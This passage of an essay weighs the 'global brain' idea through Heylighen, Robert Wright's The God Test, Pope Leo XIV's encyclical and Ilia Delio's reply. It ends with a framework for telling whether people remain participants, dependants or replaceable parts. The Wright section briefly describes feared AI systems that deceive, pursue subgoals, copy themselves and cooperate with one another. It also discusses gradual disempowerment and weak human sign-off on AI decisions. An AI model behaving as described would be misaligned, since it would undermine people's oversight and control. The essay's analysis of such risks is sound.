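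He argues that integration mostly restrains the powerful. When organisations depend on one another, none of them can easily dominate the rest, so a would-be Stalin or a robber baron loses more freedom than ordinary people do. He also argues that the Soviet Union was a bad control system because it lacked feedback. Its planners sent orders down without learning the results, and couldn't work out how many left shoes people needed. Finally, he uses Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that a feared hive in which everyone thinks alike, such as the Borg of *Star Trek*, would have too little variety to cope with trouble.

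Any shared system needs rules, and Heylighen uses traffic as an example. Drivers give up the freedom to choose which side of the road to drive on, and in return they can travel almost anywhere without crashing. The rule gives people more freedom than it takes, but it works because hardly anyone cares which side it is, as long as everyone uses the same one. People care much more about rules on what they may publish or whom they may marry.

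The argument about feedback is weaker now than when it was made. Surveillance also gives a ruler feedback. A government with cameras, payment records and software to analyse them could find out how many left shoes people need without freeing anybody. Heylighen could answer that frightened people hide what they think, so the ruler still gets poor information about the things that matter most. That is probably true of people's opinions, but much less true of their demand for goods such as shoes.

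Ashby's law doesn't settle the matter either. It concerns how much variety a system needs, which might come from different computer programs as easily as from different people. It also gives a reason to preserve only variety that is useful to the system. A company may want engineers with many different skills, but it doesn't need engineers who disagree about whether it should exist.

The 2007 paper also contains an argument against its conclusion. Heylighen argues that the world won't split into rival superorganisms because people choosing between similar options, such as video cassette formats, tend to pick the one they encounter most often. Fast communication therefore soon drives out all but one. If the same thing happens to languages, newspapers or ways of bringing up children, integration will reduce diversity.

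He was partly extrapolating from a trend towards more freedom and democracy, which has not continued. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, found that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. This removes one of his reasons for expecting freedom to grow with integration, though it doesn't show that the internet caused the decline.

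People could protect themselves by leaving only if they could survive outside society, and most no longer can. Heylighen's 2007 paper describes most individuals as "wholly dependent on society" for food, water, shelter and health. Principia Cybernetica's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* nevertheless compares today's society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can live alone as well as together.

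His argument from mutual dependence is his best, but it assumes that no member of the network is much stronger than the others. Bill Hibbard had doubted this at the first global brain workshop because he expected machines to become the largest nodes. In his slides, *Large Machines in the Global Brain*, he called people's fear of such power justified, given their long struggle for a say in their society's values.

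### The God Test

Robert Wright, who wrote *Nonzero*, puts machines at the centre of Teilhard's picture in *The God Test* (Wright, 2026). He treats AI as a threshold in the history of life on Earth, and says Teilhard never imagined that computers might rival the brains they connected. Teilhard called the noosphere a "brain of brains". Wright thinks a language model is one too, because it has absorbed a condensed version of what people have written. A network of people and such models would then be a "brain of brains of brains".

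He explains the condensing with a map of animals. One axis shows how deadly an animal is and the other how fast. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so it is more like the scorpion in these two respects. A language model makes a similar map of words with thousands of axes. It learns the positions during training from how people use words, without being given the positions or meanings.

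The map keeps patterns that millions of writers produced together but mostly loses track of who they were, which Wright doesn't dwell on. In an earlier essay, NonZero Newsletter's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, he suggested that ChatGPT's answer to a question about history is roughly what its sources would give if they could meet and vote. But the writers have contributed to a larger mind without becoming members of it. Real voters know that they are voting and can change their minds next time. The model also goes on answering if the writers die or lose their jobs.

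Wright expects machines to become an ever larger share of the global brain's neurons. NonZero Newsletter's *AI and the Noosphere, Part II* explains that this is a big change because the noosphere has so far become more powerful mainly by linking more human minds more efficiently, whereas AI adds a new kind of node that is often faster than a person and can do some things no person can.

This leads Wright to a much darker forecast than Teilhard's. He worries about systems that understand power and deception, pursue whatever subgoals work, copy themselves and cooperate with one another, and about careless people using them. He thinks humanity faces "an uncomfortably high risk of catastrophe" unless it changes how it thinks. According to Bayesian Investor's review *The God Test* (2026), Wright aimed partly to warn people better than Yudkowsky had, though the reviewer thinks Wright falls somewhat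 short. So a writer can accept much of Teilhard's story of evolution along with much of the case for alarm.

Wright's main remedy is cognitive empathy, understanding how things look to someone else. He recommends mindfulness meditation as one way to develop it. *The God Test: AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026) also discusses the remedy's political side, new forms of international governance.

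Cognitive empathy is a more realistic goal than the universal love Teilhard hoped for, because a diplomat can understand a rival without liking him. It could help if two countries are racing to build more powerful AI only because each wrongly believes the other wants to dominate it. But if one of them does want to dominate, understanding this won't end the race. Swindlers also need cognitive empathy as much as diplomats do, so it is an awkward skill to strengthen in machines.

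Wright nevertheless hopes that AI can help people acquire it. He asked Google's Gemini about the biases that stop people from seeing others' points of view, and was pleased with the answer. Anil Ananthaswamy, who reviewed the book for Undark in *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain*, finds "a curious dissonance" in warning about these models and then expecting them to rescue us. He also thinks it ironic that Wright consults Gemini while worrying that people will hand over their "cognitive sovereignty" (control of their own thinking) to AI. Wright's answer to that worry is that a market could develop for AI products that strengthen cognitive sovereignty.

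Using a dangerous technology to reduce its own dangers is not contradictory, but whether it works depends on what happens to the user. If someone talks to Gemini about a quarrel with his brother and is later better at seeing his brother's side without help, he has gained something. If he has to ask Gemini every time, he has given up some of the judgement Wright wants to protect. A company that charges by use earns more from the customer who keeps asking, so it is not obvious that the market will favour helping users improve their own judgement.

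Ananthaswamy sees another tension throughout the book. Wright wants to describe the global brain in purely material terms, yet he also argues that evolution may have a purpose and that people should align themselves with it. He says this purpose needn't come from a god. But his practical advice doesn't depend on evolution having a purpose at all, because two countries have good reason to avoid a catastrophe either way.

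### To remain or to become

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, which the Vatican notes was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Like Leo XIII, he is concerned about what a new technology does to people who work. Ilia Delio summarizes his position in her reply for the National Catholic Reporter. He argues that AI is not a neutral instrument, since any technology carries an idea of what people are, and he insists that nobody is reducible to data or performance. He opposes the hope of escaping human weakness, arguing that our limits open us to love and to God. He also notes that people now go to AI for advice, companionship and even love.

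Leo concludes that people's duty in the age of AI "is to remain profoundly human". He contrasts Jerusalem with Babel, the biblical city where people who shared one language tried to build a tower to heaven. Delio describes Leo's practical remedy as governance and protection.

Delio admires much of this but objects to the word "remain", which suggests that the human being is already finished and only needs guarding. She prefers "become" because, for Teilhard, evolution continues through us. Her best argument starts from Leo's own premise that relationships make us who we are. If so, she says, a vast new web of relationships, some of them with machines, need not end the person and could be the next stage of personal life.

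Relationships can also make a person smaller. A companion chatbot that always agrees with its user and never needs anything from him is poor preparation for marriage. Delio accepts that more connection isn't enough, and asks whether we are becoming more loving or merely more complex. She points out that Teilhard knew convergence could also end in totalitarianism. She and Leo therefore fear much the same thing, but he relies more on rules to prevent it, while she relies more on a deeper inner life.

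Her criticism of "remain" is partly unfair, since a woman can remain honest while she changes in every other way. "Become" has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Bostrom's uploads, who outsourced their thinking piece by piece until nobody was left, were also becoming something new. An inner life gives limited protection to a warehouse worker whose employer tracks her every movement. She also needs a law or a union, which favours Leo's remedy, at least as the place to start.

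### Participants, dependants and replaceable parts

People who talk about "integration" often don't distinguish between three outcomes. A person inside a larger mind may be a participant, who can change what that mind does; a dependant, who needs it but can't steer it; or a replaceable part, who does useful work that something else could do just as well.

| Outcome | Evidence that would show it |
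|---|---|
| Participants | Decisions change when people object, even if the change costs the operator money |
| Dependants | People manage worse without the system than they did before it existed, and their objections change little |
| Replaceable parts | Output holds up when people leave, and nobody offers them more to come back |

These outcomes can overlap. Nearly everyone depends on the electricity grid, but voters also participate because they can remove the government that regulates it. A firm may find it easy to replace any one employee but still need people, which gives employees some power if they act together. They lose that power when machines can replace all of them, which is the worry behind research on gradual disempowerment.

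In his 2007 paper, Heylighen expects the network to achieve "high-level, creative intelligence" without human supervision. If it does, people will depend on the network much more than it depends on them, so the mutual dependence that was supposed to restrain dictators will be mostly one-sided.

Satisfaction and heavy use are not good evidence that people participate. Dependants who are well cared for may be very satisfied, and people use a system heavily when they have no alternative. Approving decisions can also be misleading evidence. An official who signs off 400 AI decisions an hour has nine seconds for each, and may not be taking part in any of them.

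To test whether the official has real control, an auditor could slip a few plainly wrong decisions into her queue, count how many she stops, and see whether her refusals stand. To test for dependence, a hospital could switch off its diagnostic software for a day, with extra staff on hand, and compare its doctors' accuracy with their record from before they had the software. To find out whether people are replaceable, an economist could look at how an employer responds when a group of them resigns. Raising wages would show that it still needs them, while buying more computing time instead would suggest that it doesn't.
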